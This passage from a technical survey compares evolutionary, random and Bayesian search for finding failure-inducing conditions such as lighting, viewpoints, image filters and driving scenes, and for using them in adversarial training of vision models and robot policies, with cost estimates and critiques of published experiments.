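| Eva-VLA | CMA-ES | 500 settings | Unoptimized settings | Limits on light and patch position; any rotation allowed | Examples on a real arm |
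| FLARE | Parzen estimator | 300 lights, five tasks each | New random light each episode | Retrained policies still succeed | 40 to 80 trials per condition on a real arm |

None of the five compares its optimizer with random search on the same query budget, so their results can't establish that CMA-ES, a genetic algorithm or Bayesian optimization found failures with fewer queries than random search would have needed. The results do show that the models fail under some conditions within the stated ranges, and the tests on real objects and robots show that some of these failures also occur outside simulation.

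For images, a fair comparison would draw up to 4,000 random lights per photograph and plot robust accuracy against the number of queries for both methods. With a subset of 30 photographs, this would take at most 120,000 relightings, a tenth of the number in the main ITA test.

For robots, random search should also be allowed to run more episodes on the lights that look worst. With FLARE's 1,500 episodes, it could try 300 random lights once each and then run the 30 worst for another 40 episodes each. A partial check would take less work. The first 50 trials in every FLARE search were random, so retesting the worst of those 50 lights on new episodes would show how much the 250 guided trials added.

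## Training with a search for every image

Adversarial training requires a search for every training image in every epoch (one pass through the training set), while testing a finished model requires only one search per test image. Two experiments used evolutionary search for this training and compared it with random search given the same number of queries, a comparison missing from the attack studies. In both, evolutionary search produced more robust models. Nobody appears to have tried this kind of training with Bayesian optimization.

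### What the queries cost

An ordinary training step takes one forward pass per image, lasting $f$ seconds, and one backward pass, lasting $b$ seconds. A search with $k$ queries adds $k$ renders of $r$ seconds each, $k$ more forward passes, and the time $o$ that the search method itself needs to choose each query. For $n$ images and $E$ epochs, the total is

$$T = nE\,\left[\,f + b + k\,(r + f + o)\,\right]$$

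Training therefore takes $1 + k(r+f+o)/(f+b)$ times as long as it would without a search. The table gives this multiple for a search with no overhead of its own, assuming the forward and backward passes take equal time.

| Queries per image | Rendering takes no time | Rendering takes as long as a forward pass | Rendering takes ten times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 11 | 56 |
| 50 | 26 | 51 | 276 |
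| 225 | 114 | 226 | 1,239 |

Simple filters such as rotation belong near the first column and detailed 3D scenes near the last. Using more processors shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation.

### One genetic generation per epoch

A genetic algorithm usually runs for many generations. Volpi and Murino's used 1,000 fitness evaluations, and running that many for every image would make training take about 500 times as long. *Fuzz Testing based Data Augmentation to Improve Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Gao, Saha and colleagues, 2020) introduces SENSEI, which spreads the generations over the training run instead. It gives each training image its own population of settings and runs one generation per epoch.

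In the first epoch, the network trains on the unaltered images, and the program draws a random population of settings for each image. In each later epoch, the program creates new settings, usually ten, from the image's stored population. It applies each one to the original image and computes the loss under the current weights. The version with the highest loss becomes that epoch's training image, and the best new settings become the parents for the next epoch. Distortions don't accumulate across epochs because the program always starts from the original image.

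Each setting lists one amount per transformation. The easier version of the experiment uses rotations of up to 30°, shifts of up to a tenth of the image size and a slight shear. The harder version adds zoom, brightness and contrast. Crossover works as in Volpi and Murino's algorithm, and mutation changes a single amount.

Keeping the population helps when a failure requires a particular combination of amounts. Suppose a network fails only if the rotation, shift and shear each fall in a particular fifth of their range, which makes 0.8% of all settings harmful. Ten fresh random draws have a 7.7% chance of including at least one harmful setting. But if the stored population already contains a harmful setting, a mutated copy keeps two of its three amounts and has a 20% chance of also being harmful. Ten such copies have an 89% chance of including at least one harmful setting. In practice, only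 some of the ten descend from that parent, so the advantage is smaller.

The weights change between epochs, so last epoch's losses are out of date. This does little harm to SENSEI because it stores only settings and scores every new one on the current network. However, the published algorithm considers only the new settings as candidates, so it loses a parent that is still the worst known condition unless crossover or mutation happens to recreate it. Scoring the best parent again would avoid this and take one more query per image.

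Storing ten settings of three numbers for each of 50,000 images takes only about 6 megabytes. CMA-ES could carry over its state in the same way, since a search over seven parameters needs only about 50 numbers per image for its mean, step size, covariance matrix and evolution paths. A Gaussian process is harder to carry over because it is fitted to past losses, which the program would have to discard or treat as increasingly noisy as they age.

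### SENSEI and worst-of-ten on equal queries

Gao and colleagues trained 15 networks on five image datasets: traffic signs, clothing, the small photographs of CIFAR-10, faces and house numbers. They compared SENSEI with random augmentation, which applies one random change to each image in each epoch without scoring it, and with Engstrom and colleagues' worst-of-ten training. Both SENSEI and worst-of-ten training scored ten settings per image. The table gives robust accuracy averaged over the networks.

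| Training | Queries per image per epoch | Three transformations | Six transformations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0 | 4.8% | 0.5% |
| Random augmentation | 0 | 65.8% | 43.8% |
| Worst-of-ten | 10 | 75.3% | 59.4% |
| SENSEI | 10 | 79.9% | 66.0% |

SENSEI beat worst-of-ten on every network tested, by 1.7 to 7.7 points with three transformations and by 1.6 to 11.9 with six. The test with six excluded the two face networks. On the other 13, the average lead grew from 4.5 points with three transformations to 6.6 with six, which is consistent with random draws hitting the harmful settings less often in a larger range. Each result is an average of five training runs, so chance is unlikely to explain such a consistent lead.

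Random augmentation accounts for most of the improvement over standard training and needs no queries. With three transformations, random augmentation added 61 points, scoring ten random settings added another 10, and the genetic algorithm added 5 more.

The robust accuracies are upper bounds because Gao and colleagues test only a fixed set of versions of each image, and count the image as robust if the network classifies them all correctly. They don't give the size of the set. It was probably coarser than five values for each of six transformations, which would make 15,625 versions per image, or 156 million queries for 10,000 test images. A coarse set misses failures for all the training methods, and it is unclear whether it would favour one of them.

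Gao and colleagues also report that the training loss stayed higher under SENSEI than under worst-of-ten, which they take as evidence that SENSEI finds worse settings. This is weak evidence by itself, because the two runs produce different networks and a less accurate network also has a higher loss. SENSEI's higher robust accuracy makes a better search the more likely explanation, but running both searches on the same network would test this directly.

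Training for robustness did not greatly reduce accuracy on unaltered images, which rose by 1 to 3 points on four of the five datasets and fell by 3 points on the clothing dataset.

Changing the loss can also improve on worst-of-ten. The 2019 work on invariance-inducing regularization kept the ten random draws but added a loss term that penalizes different answers to different versions of an image. That method reduced the error rate under attack by 21.9% relative to worst-of-ten, and SENSEI reduced it by 23.5% on CIFAR-10 with a similar network and the same two transformations. The difference is too small to rank the methods, since they ran in different software. An engineer could also combine them.

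### How many queries the population saves

The experiments on population size allow a rough estimate of how many queries SENSEI saves. Gao and colleagues trained one network on each of three sets of images with populations of 3 to 30.

| Network | Worst-of-ten | SENSEI, 3 | SENSEI, 5 | SENSEI, 10 | SENSEI, 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 83.3% | 83.2% | 86.1% | 88.7% | 89.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 64.9% | 61.7% | 65.7% | 67.9% | 70.1% |
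| Clothing | 79.2% | 75.0% | 79.3% | 81.2% | 83.1% |

SENSEI with five queries per image matched or beat random search with ten on all three networks, so it needed about half as many queries. On traffic signs it needed only three, about 70% fewer. Training with a population of five also took about half as long as with a population of ten. These savings are uncertain because the clothing network reached 83.6% with a population of ten in the main experiment, 2.4 points more than in this one. Since that difference is unexplained, the population at which SENSEI matches random search with ten queries could be somewhat below or above five.

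Increasing the population size from 3 to 10 raised robust accuracy by about six points on each network. Increasing it from 10 to 30 added only one to two points and made training take 2.7 to 2.8 times as long. Gao and colleagues recommend a population of 10 to 15.

The training-time formula predicts these times fairly well. If the forward and backward passes take equal time and rendering takes none, it predicts that training time grows by a factor of 2.7 from 10 to 30 queries, and that training with 10 queries takes six times as long as standard training. The measured ratio to standard training was 5.6 to 6.0. The formula is less accurate for the step from 3 to 10 queries, where training time grew by a factor of 3.2 to 3.5 instead of the predicted 2.4.

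### Skipping images that are already robust

Some images need no search because the network already classifies every version of them correctly. A variant called SENSEI-SA stops running the search on an image once its loss falls to 0.001 or less, meaning the network gives the correct label a probability of at least 99.9%. It resumes the search if the loss rises above that threshold. The table gives robust accuracy with three transformations and training time in minutes.

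| Images | Worst-of-ten | SENSEI | SENSEI-SA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 84.0%; 18 | 88.2%; 19 | 86.1%; 12 |
| Clothing | 75.1%; 28 | 79.7%; 29 | 78.6%; 21 |
| CIFAR-10 | 65.8%; 192 | 70.7%; 158 | 69.4%; 120 |
| Faces | 76.9%; 946 | 81.8%; 962 | 81.1%; 952 |
| House numbers | 75.7%; 59 | 80.2%; 59 | 79.7%; 52 |

SENSEI takes about as long as worst-of-ten on four of the five sets, so the genetic algorithm adds almost no overhead. It was faster on the fifth, CIFAR-10, but nothing in the method explains why, since both methods make the same number of forward passes. Skipping easy images cut training time by an average of 25% across the networks, relative to worst-of-ten, and lowered SENSEI's robust accuracy by half a point to two points. It saved no time on the face set, which took by far the longest to train on. The task there is to predict a person's age, and few images become easy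 enough to skip.

Robust accuracy was 7 to 20 points lower when the program replaced the loss threshold with a looser rule, skipping an image as soon as the network classified all its current versions correctly. This fits the theory of random draws, since ten correct answers rule out only large regions of failure. Requiring a very small loss leaves a margin for the versions the program hasn't tried.

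The best threshold depends on the images. On traffic signs, a threshold of 0.0001 cut training time by 44% without reducing robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a threshold of 0.1 cut training time to 1.3 times that of standard training, but robust accuracy fell from 68% to 52%.

### The transformation time nobody counted

The training times leave out the image transformations, which Gao and colleagues ran on the main processor while the graphics processors trained the network. This omission is common practice and is reasonable for rotating a small image, provided the main processor keeps up. If the images had to be rendered instead, most of the computation would go uncounted.

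Making ten versions of each of 50,000 CIFAR-10 images in every one of 200 epochs produces about 100 million transformed images. If a 3D renderer took 10 milliseconds per image, rendering would take more than 11 days on one processor, compared with 158 minutes of counted training time. Slow rendering has already affected how training against camera positions is designed. *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) renders objects with a neural radiance field, a network that learns to produce views of an object from new angles. It calls training and rendering such a network extremely time-consuming, and switches to a faster version, Instant-NGP.

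In *Towards Building Robust DNN Applications*, Yokoyama, Onoue and Kikuchi tested augmentation methods at Fujitsu on the company's own images of graphical user interfaces. Augmentation based on a genetic algorithm produced more robust image classifiers than two random methods. In interviews, developers asked that augmentation not slow down training and that it extend to other tasks.

### Retraining on stored failures

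A simpler method, retraining, searches only once, after the network has been trained in the usual way. The engineer finds a bad setting for every image, adds the altered images to the training set and trains the network a little longer. Gao and colleagues gave retraining the same total number of queries as SENSEI. If SENSEI used ten queries per image in each of 100 epochs, retraining used the worst of 1,000 versions of each image and then ran for five more epochs.

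Retraining averaged 78% robust accuracy on traffic signs, 68% on clothing, 44% on CIFAR-10, 70% on faces and 68% on house numbers. SENSEI scored 10 to 12 points higher on four of the datasets and 27 points higher on CIFAR-10. Even random augmentation, which makes no queries, did better than retraining on CIFAR-10, averaging 57%.

One explanation is that the failures became stale, since other settings may be worse after a few updates. But the comparison doesn't isolate this effect, because SENSEI also trained on altered images for nearly the whole run and saw many versions of each image, while retraining used one fixed version of each for five epochs. A fairer test would give both plans the same number of updates on altered images. The result does show that a modest search throughout training worked better than a thorough search at the end.

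### Training against CMA-ES and ASD

Venkatesh and colleagues used far more queries per image. They continued training their traffic-sign classifier until convergence against one attack at a time, with 225 evaluations per image for each attack. One of the attacks was ASD, the hybrid of CMA-ES sampling and gradient steps described earlier. Random augmentation rendered new signs at random without scoring them. The table gives robust accuracy, with one column for each attack used in testing.

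| Training method | 7 parameters, tested with grid search and PGD | 17 parameters, tested with ASD | 17 parameters, tested with PGD from random starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random augmentation | 45% | 20% | 35% |
| Random search | 73% | 31% | 52% |
| CMA-ES | 89% | 38% | 64% |
| PGD from random starts | 80% | 55% | 73% |
| ASD | 89% | 63% | 73% |

With seven parameters, CMA-ES did as well as ASD with much less computation and without a gradient from the renderer. It also did 16 points better than random search, which is the best evidence so far that derivative-free search is worth the queries it uses in training. The test set may have only 56 images, in which case the 16 points amount to nine images. That gap could be partly luck but is unlikely to be all luck.

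An attack's strength against the original classifier didn't fully predict its value in training. PGD from random starts was slightly stronger than CMA-ES on the original classifier, yet the classifier trained against it ended up nine points less robust. A likely reason is that the search has to keep finding failures as training makes them rarer. With random search, for example, if 1% of the range is harmful, 225 draws find a failure 90% of the time. Once training has reduced that share to 0.1%, they find one only 20% of the time, so training slows down.

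With 17 parameters, the ranking of the classifiers depends on the attack used to test them. Classifiers trained with ASD lead those trained with CMA-ES by 25 points when tested with ASD, but tie with those trained on PGD from random starts when tested with PGD. Each test used 50,000 evaluations, and ASD found more failures than PGD on every classifier. Each classifier's lower score is more informative, and by that measure ASD training ranks first at 63% and PGD training second at 55%.

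This ranking is uncertain, though. Training can make a classifier especially resistant to the attack it trained against, so testing with ASD may overstate the ASD-trained classifier's robustness. A fairer test would use an attack not used in training, or count an image as robust only if it is classified correctly under both attacks. The test set also has only 56 images, so the difference between 63% and 55% is four or five images.

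CMA-ES did clearly worse than both gradient methods in both tests, probably because 25 generations were again too few for 17 parameters. The gap was even wider in training against pasted patches. Venkatesh and colleagues allowed at most 25 evaluations per image to choose the colours and position of an 8 by 8 patch, which they treat as 66 parameters. By default, CMA-ES would use 16 samples per generation for 66 parameters, so the search would end before completing its second generation. On 1,000 test images, the classifier trained with CMA-ES had a robust accuracy of 5%, compared with 56% for PGD and 60% for ASD.

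Defences designed for small pixel changes didn't help much either. In the test with seven parameters, TRADES reached 28% accuracy and local linearization reached 30%, compared with 27% for the undefended classifier.

### The load of 225 evaluations

The traffic-sign set is small. It has 200 images for each of 56 signs, of which about 10,000 are for training, so each epoch needs

$$10{,}000 \times 225 = 2.25 \text{ million}$$

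evaluations. At 1 millisecond per evaluation this takes 38 minutes, and at 10 milliseconds it takes more than six hours. Venkatesh and colleagues give neither the number of epochs nor the training time. With rendering left out, training against CMA-ES takes 46 to 114 times as long as ordinary training, depending on the relative length of the backward pass. For ASD the multiple is 180 to 200, because most of its evaluations also include a backward pass.

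The method doesn't scale well to large datasets. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, so one epoch would take 288 million evaluations, or 80 hours at 1 millisecond each.

Starting training with a weak search can reduce the load. *Amata* (2020) argues that a coarse maximum is enough early in training, so it starts with a few large PGD steps and moves to more, smaller ones. Raising the budget steadily from 25 to 225 evaluations would take 44% fewer queries than using 225 throughout. It is untested whether CMA-ES training would keep its robustness under such a schedule.

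### Are Gaussian processes too slow for training?

The usual objection to Bayesian optimization in training is that the work grows with the cube of the number of scores. In a search this short, the cube hardly matters. Solving the Gaussian-process equations for $n$ scores takes about $n^3/3$ operations. Even if the program starts from scratch after every query, a search of 225 queries needs

$$\sum_{n=1}^{225} \frac{n^3}{3} \approx \frac{225^4}{12} \approx 2 \times 10^8$$

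operations per image. A single forward pass through ResNet50 takes about 4 billion multiplications, roughly twenty times as many.

Two other tasks take more work. Refitting the length scales requires solving the equations again for every value tried, which takes about $10^{10}$ operations in total at 50 trials per query. Maximizing the acquisition function requires computing the variance at many candidate settings, which adds about $4 \times 10^9$ operations at 1,000 candidates per query. Together, these tasks take as many operations as three or four forward passes through ResNet50. The search makes 225 such passes, so by operation count alone, Bayesian optimization adds little computation.

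Measured times are much longer. *Information Theoretic Bayesian Optimization over the Probability Simplex* (2026) reports a median of 0.046 seconds per iteration for a standard method with two parameters and 0.112 seconds with ten, on a machine with a graphics processor. At those speeds, 225 queries add 10 to 25 seconds of overhead per image. For the 10,000 traffic signs, the overhead is 29 to 70 hours per epoch, while the queries themselves might take 38 minutes.

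More elaborate models are slower still. *Regime-Adaptive Bayesian Optimization via Dirichlet Process Mixtures of Gaussian Processes* (2026) reports that, on a problem with six parameters and a single processor, its method took 32 seconds per iteration just to fit its model, and a competing method, SAASBO, took 18. The paper calls this time negligible for its intended uses, such as drug discovery and fusion reactor design, where one evaluation takes seconds to minutes. At 225 queries per image, SAASBO would need more than a year for one epoch of training on traffic signs.

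*Facilitating Database Tuning with Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (2021) measured how long several optimizers took to choose the next setting for a database. Those based on a single Gaussian process took more than 10 seconds after 200 iterations and more than a minute after 400. A genetic algorithm had the lowest overhead, and the Parzen estimator that FLARE uses stayed below a second. The paper attributes the Gaussian-process delays to cubic growth, and the rise from 200 to 400 iterations is consistent with that. But solving the equations once with 200 scores takes about 2.7 million operations, which a modern processor finishes in about a millisecond. The program must therefore have solved them thousands of times or spent most of the ten seconds on other work.

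Refitting the Gaussian process often causes most of the overhead. *Adaptive Pruning for Increased Robustness and Reduced Computational Overhead* (2025), which uses Gaussian processes to speed up chemistry calculations, found that refitting took up most of the running time. Fitting the length scales on a small, fixed-size subset of the data cut the average run from 28.3 to 12.6 minutes. *Accelerating LISA inference with Gaussian processes* (2025), on gravitational waves, refits only at every second iteration in some of its runs. Even so, overhead made up most of the running time whenever the function was quick to evaluate. *Inducing Point Allocation for Sparse Gaussian Processes in High-Throughput Bayesian Optimisation* (2023) shows that sparse Gaussian processes, which summarize the data with a limited number of points, keep the overhead roughly constant as a run goes on.

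### When the overhead pays for itself

*Practical Bayesian Optimization for Variable Cost Objectives* (2017) notes that researchers usually treat the overhead as negligible, which may be wrong when evaluations are cheap. *Acquisition for Spherical-Linear Bayesian Optimization on the Cube* (2026) splits running time into fitting the model, choosing the query and evaluating it, then works out which method would win for any evaluation time. The same approach gives a simple rule for training. Suppose Bayesian optimization needs $s$ times fewer queries than random search, a query takes $q$ seconds and choosing it takes $o$ seconds. Bayesian optimization then saves time only if

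$$q > \frac{o}{s - 1}$$

In the attack with procedural noise, $s$ was between 2.6 and 5.2. With an overhead of 0.05 seconds, Bayesian optimization is faster only if a query takes at least 12 to 31 milliseconds, depending on $s$. A slow renderer takes that long, but an image filter with a small network doesn't. SENSEI's CIFAR-10 runs took about 0.1 milliseconds per query, assuming all the networks trained for 200 epochs. Adding 0.046 seconds to each query would have increased the time from 158 minutes to about 53 days.

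Better software could change this. Each image in a training batch of 128 has its own search, so the searches can run in parallel, with each round of Bayesian optimization choosing and rendering one setting per image. The images could also share length scales, which the program would refit once per epoch instead of after every query. The remaining work is about $4 \times 10^9$ operations per image, or 40 seconds per epoch of traffic signs at $10^{12}$ operations per second. A real program would run more slowly, but this estimate suggests that the obstacle is the available software rather than the matrix algebra.

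### Bayesian optimization once per driving scene

No published vision experiment appears to run Bayesian optimization for every image inside a training loop. The closest case, from work on self-driving cars, runs a search once per scene instead of once per epoch.

*AdvSim* (Wang, Pun and colleagues, 2021) alters recorded traffic scenes to make a self-driving system plan a collision. The search changes a nearby vehicle's path within the limits of how a real vehicle can move, and a simulator updates the self-driving car's laser scans to match. The altered path is not allowed to cross the one the human driver took, so the human's path remains a valid answer and the scene can serve as training data.

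The paper compares five search methods on a planner called P3, which collided in 8.5% of the original scenes. Bayesian optimization raised this to 28.5% with 75 queries per scene, and a genetic algorithm raised it to 23.3% with 1,600. The method called random search reached 14.7% with 100 queries, but it adds or subtracts steps from a fixed set of directions, so it doesn't test independent draws. Elsewhere the paper gives 32.0% for what seems to be the same Bayesian search, an unexplained difference. The lead over the genetic algorithm is still impressive, given that Bayesian optimization used about a twentieth of the queries.

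Each query took about three seconds of GPU time, so an overhead of a tenth of a second would hardly matter. Searching all 3,953 training scenes once takes about 240 GPU-hours, and repeating the search in each of 50 epochs would take about 12,000.

Wang and colleagues instead generated the harmful scenes in advance and added them to the training data. This lowered P3's collision rate on harmful scenes from 32.0% to 17.7%. But training on difficult real scenes, without any search, lowered it to 21.1%, so the search contributed about a quarter of the improvement. If the test used the 409 validation scenes, that 3.4-point difference could be due to chance. The test scenes may also be the ones the search found for the original planner. If so, a new search against the retrained planner would probably cause more collisions.

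### Successors in 2025 and 2026

There seems to be no direct successor to SENSEI from 2025 or 2026 that trains an image model while keeping a population of settings for every image. Dong and colleagues describe the general idea as co-evolution, in which attacks and defences develop in response to each other. SENSEI fits half of this description, because its settings evolve but its network learns by gradient descent.

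*RAISE* (2026), the most similar recent work, is outside computer vision. It uses a language model to write heuristics, which are short rules for solving a planning problem, and an evolutionary search to find problems on which the best current heuristic does badly. The search has 18 parameters and a population of eight. Unlike SENSEI, RAISE starts each search from a new random population and looks for conditions under which one heuristic does badly, instead of searching separately for every training example.

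## Training with one search shared by many images

Running a separate search for every image soon takes too long when rendering is slow. The alternative is to search for one harmful setting at a time, score it on a sample of images, and train on many images under that setting. This takes far fewer queries, but it can miss conditions that harm only a few images.

### A renderer that takes one second

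Galella, Wehrheim and colleagues (2026), in *MAPS*, use CMA-ES on 3D scenes with nine parameters: four for the camera, three for the light and two for the background colour. Blender, a 3D graphics program, renders each scene, and the search can't use gradients because the rendering pipeline isn't differentiable. Each run draws six settings per generation and lasts up to 100 generations, so it can take 600 renders. (Hansen's default population for nine parameters is ten, although the paper gives it as six.)

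Suppose each render takes one second and the training set has 10,000 images. A full search takes ten minutes per image, so one epoch would take 69 days on a single processor, and 100 epochs would take 19 years.

Most of the searches by Galella and colleagues were much shorter. The researchers wanted to check that their 2,618 3D models were usable, so they searched for a view from which a classifier recognised each object. For one classifier, ViT-B/16, the median search ended after seven generations, or 42 renders. Even 42 renders per image would take nearly five days per epoch. A search for the worst view would probably take longer, because it can't stop at the first success.

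A shared search could score each of its 600 settings on a sample of 100 images. Those 60,000 renders would take about 17 hours, and rendering all 10,000 training images under the resulting setting would take another three. The program can store those images and reuse them in later epochs. Doing both the search and the full rendering ten times during training would take about eight days.

Sharing one search works best if the same conditions make many objects hard to classify. Sensitivity tests by Galella and colleagues suggest this is partly true. They rendered each object in 5,000 random scenes and estimated how strongly each parameter affected 20 classifiers. Camera distance and elevation were among the three most important parameters for every classifier, while lighting mattered less.

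However, sharing the distance parameter is risky. The camera's distance ranges from 1 to 8 units, so an object 200 pixels wide at the near limit is only about 25 pixels wide at the far limit. A shared search would probably move the camera towards the far limit, where even people may no longer recognise some objects.

### One list of filters for the whole training set

Volpi and Murino built a shared search into training, using the ordered lists of image filters described earlier. The training program starts with a set containing a single list, which leaves the image unchanged. It searches for the list that most reduces the current network's accuracy on a sample of training images and adds that list to the set. It then trains the network for a while, applying a list drawn at random from the set to each image, before searching again with the updated network.

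For CIFAR-10, the program ran 100 searches with five epochs of training after each. Random search tried 100 lists per search. The genetic algorithm started with ten random lists and ran for ten generations, which makes 110 fitness evaluations. Each evaluation used 2,000 training images, so the searches took

$$100 \times 100 \times 2{,}000 = 20 \text{ million}, \qquad 100 \times 110 \times 2{,}000 = 22 \text{ million}$$

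forward passes. Over the same period, the network trained on $100 \times 5 \times 50{,}000 = 25$ million images, and the final epochs added more.

Each training image needs a forward and a backward pass. If the two take equal time, the searches added at most 40% to 44% to the computation, not counting the time to apply the filters. Running ten queries for every image would have made the same training take six times as long.

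The same budget would still be too large for the slow renderer, since 20 million renders at one second each would take 231 days. Volpi and Murino used a much smaller budget for CamVid, a set of street scenes in which a network labels every pixel. They scored each list on 30 images and searched once every ten epochs, for 300 epochs. With random search, that is about 90,000 queries, which would take 25 hours at one second each. Using so few images is less of a problem here than in ordinary classification because each image contains 172,800 labelled pixels, though neighbouring pixels tend to fail together.

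The set never drops a list, which helps the network retain what it learned from old failures but leaves less training for new ones. Half the training images use the newest list after the first search, but only about 1% do after the hundredth. Over the 500 epochs, the program applies the first list to each image about 21 times on average and the fiftieth list only three or four times. The share of unaltered images in the training data also falls to about 1%, yet accuracy on unaltered test images stayed at 94.6%, the same as with standard training.

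### Does genetic search find worse lists?

The genetic algorithm beat random search on handwritten digits, and its advantage on CIFAR-10 also looks large. Random search found lists of five filters that reduced a standard network's accuracy to 72.4%, while the genetic algorithm's lists reduced it to 56.5%. But the genetic algorithm had about three times as many evaluations, because its result is the best of three runs of 1,010 evaluations each, compared with 1,000 random draws. The results also varied widely between the three trained networks, with a standard deviation of 15 points for the genetic search.

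In a test on face detection, random search had a larger budget than a genetic algorithm but lowered the detection rate less. The program tested is widely used and found 87.8% of faces in unaltered photographs. Random search tried 15,000 lists on each sample of 1,000 photographs, while the genetic algorithm used about 6,060 evaluations in total across six runs. With three filters, random search cut the detection rate to 78.9% and the genetic algorithm cut it to 70.5%. With five filters, the rates were 51.6% for random search and 17.4% for the genetic algorithm.

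This is good evidence that the genetic algorithm searches long lists more efficiently than random sampling does. It is weaker evidence about the detector, because Volpi and Murino noticed that failures tended to occur when the filters obscured features such as the nose.

### How much the search adds to training

Volpi and Murino compared their method with random augmentation, which gives each image a random list without any search. They then ran a new genetic search against each trained network. The table gives accuracy under the worst list found. For CamVid, accuracy is the share of pixels labelled correctly.

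| Images | Standard training | Random augmentation | Training with random search | Training with genetic search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 12.2% | 92.7% | 97.9% | 97.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 56.5% | 86.2% | 86.7% | 91.3% |
| CamVid | 31.1% | 81.1% | 82.4% | 82.2% |

Random augmentation again accounts for most of the improvement. Searching added another five points on digits but only about one on CamVid, and the genetic algorithm did no better than random search on either.

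The genetic algorithm's lead on CIFAR-10 is uncertain. The accuracy of networks trained with random search has a standard deviation of five points over three runs, so the average has a standard error of about three points. One unlucky run could explain much of the 4.6-point gap. When the test lists came from random search instead, the gap was only 1.1 points.

The comparison with random augmentation on CIFAR-10 also gives the searches an unfair advantage, because the networks that used them trained for at least 500 epochs and the randomly augmented ones for 200. On digits and CamVid, the training lengths were equal.

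The genetic algorithm's advantage in training was probably small partly because its searches were short. Each search had only 110 evaluations, about a third of the 310 the algorithm needed on digits to reach the most damaging 0.1% of lists. Each search also started from ten new random lists. Volpi and Murino didn't try starting from lists that had harmed the network in earlier searches, although SENSEI does something similar by keeping its population between epochs.

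Training on searched lists also helped with images from other sources. Networks trained only on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, recognised 36.5% of photographed house numbers after standard training, 39.5% after random augmentation, 47.4% after training with random search and 48.9% after training with genetic search. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on STL, a set of photographs with similar classes, the corresponding figures were 46.6%, 50.3%, 52.6% and 53.4%. The two kinds of search again gave similar results, and both did better than random augmentation. Because the new images don't depend on the filters used in training, these gains can't come merely from the networks learning to resist those filters.

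### Failures specific to one image

Searching separately for each image can find more failures than any single shared setting, as the earlier example of fog and low sun showed. A model can therefore have high accuracy under the worst shared list even if many images can each be made to fail. Volpi and Murino say they are not looking for transformations that fool single images, so their 91.3% on CIFAR-10 can't be compared with the robust accuracies in the SENSEI experiments.

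Training with a shared search can also miss settings that badly harm a small group of images, because the search selects settings that harm most images slightly. Suppose cyclists appear in 2% of scenes and low sun makes the network miss all of them, while fog causes errors in 5% of scenes. A shared search that counts errors will choose fog. The program can reduce this problem by running a separate search for each class or by keeping several harmful settings instead of one.

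### Camera positions shared within a class

*Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* introduced Viewpoint-Invariant Adversarial Training (VIAT) to make classifiers robust to changes in viewpoint. The search varies six parameters, three for the camera's rotation and three for its position. For each object, it learns a mixture of several normal distributions, so that one can cover harmful views from above while another covers harmful views from behind. As in the distribution search described earlier, the objective rewards a high average loss and a wide spread of views.

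The renderer is a neural radiance field, which is differentiable, but computing gradients for a full image takes a great deal of memory. VIAT therefore estimates how to move each distribution from queries alone, using a natural evolution strategy. For a single normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and leaving out the reward for spread, the mean changes by

$$m \leftarrow m + \alpha\, \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L_i\, \sigma\, r_i$$

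where $r_i$ is a random draw from a standard normal distribution, $L_i$ is the loss at $m + \sigma r_i$, and $\alpha$ is the step size. Suppose the camera's horizontal angle has a mean of 10° and a standard deviation of 5°, and two draws of $+1$ and $-1$ give losses of 2.4 at 15° and 0.8 at 5°. The average in the formula is $(2.4 \times 5 - 0.8 \times 5)/2 = 4$, so with $\alpha = 1$ the mean moves to 14°. Unlike CMA-ES, this update uses the losses themselves, so it depends on their scale.

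VIAT saves queries by running the search on only some of the objects in each epoch. Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023) explain in *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, an extended version of the same work, that searching the whole dataset in every epoch would be too slow. VIAT instead picks objects at random from each class and updates only their distributions. The training set has 1,000 objects in 100 classes, so updating one object per class would take 100 searches per epoch instead of 1,000.

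Objects in the same class also share distributions, so a training view of one chair may use a camera position drawn from the distribution found for another. This relies on the team's observation that harmful viewpoints often carry over within a class. Sharing also gives each object a wider variety of views, which reduces the risk that the classifier learns to resist only a few. According to Ruan and colleagues, earlier training on adversarial views by Alcorn and colleagues made classifiers more robust on the objects used in training but didn't generalise to new ones.

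Ruan and colleagues report that VIAT made several kinds of classifier more robust, including on new objects, and did better than the alternatives they tested. They also say their search is 160 times faster than its predecessor, ViewFool. Much of that gain may come from the faster renderer, Instant-NGP, so the speedup doesn't measure how many queries the search saves.

Sharing one search within a class still misses views that are harmful for only one object. For example, a side view may hide the handle of one mug but not another, and the program will find the first mug's worst view only if it runs a separate search for that mug.

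### Fine-tuning a robot on scenes it can sometimes handle

Sharing a search is even more useful for robot policies, because each query is a whole episode. The FLARE paper treats repeated searches as too slow for training. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead runs one search, collects many harmful scenes and fine-tunes the policy on them. Its method, Q-DEG, varies 25 parameters that set the positions of the objects, camera and light, the camera's angle, and the colours of the table and of reflections.

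Moving objects can make an instruction no longer match the scene. If the robot must pick up "the bowl next to the plate", the bowl has to stay near the plate. Q-DEG repairs mismatched scenes by moving the objects as little as possible until the instruction fits again.

The program runs the robot four times in each scene and calculates the failure rate. If all four episodes fail, it sets the rate to zero, because the scene may be impossible and provides no successful episode to learn from. One success proves that the task can be done, so any scene that passes this check is solvable. However, the check can reject solvable scenes in which the robot nearly always fails. A scene with a true failure rate of 90% has a 66% chance of producing four failures.

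Q-DEG is a form of quality-diversity search. It sorts scenes by the policy's internal activations at the start of the episode, reduced to two numbers and divided into a grid of 100 by 100 cells. CMA-ES proposes the scenes. Its score for a scene with failure rate $F$ is $F - t$, where $t$ is a threshold for the scene's cell that starts at zero and rises with each harmful scene:

$$t \leftarrow 0.9\,t + 0.1 \max(F, t)$$

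If the first scene in a cell has a failure rate of 75%, it scores 0.75 and the threshold rises to 0.075. After ten such scenes the threshold is 0.49, so an eleventh scores 0.26. The search therefore gradually moves on to other kinds of scene. Scenes that needed repair also lose points.

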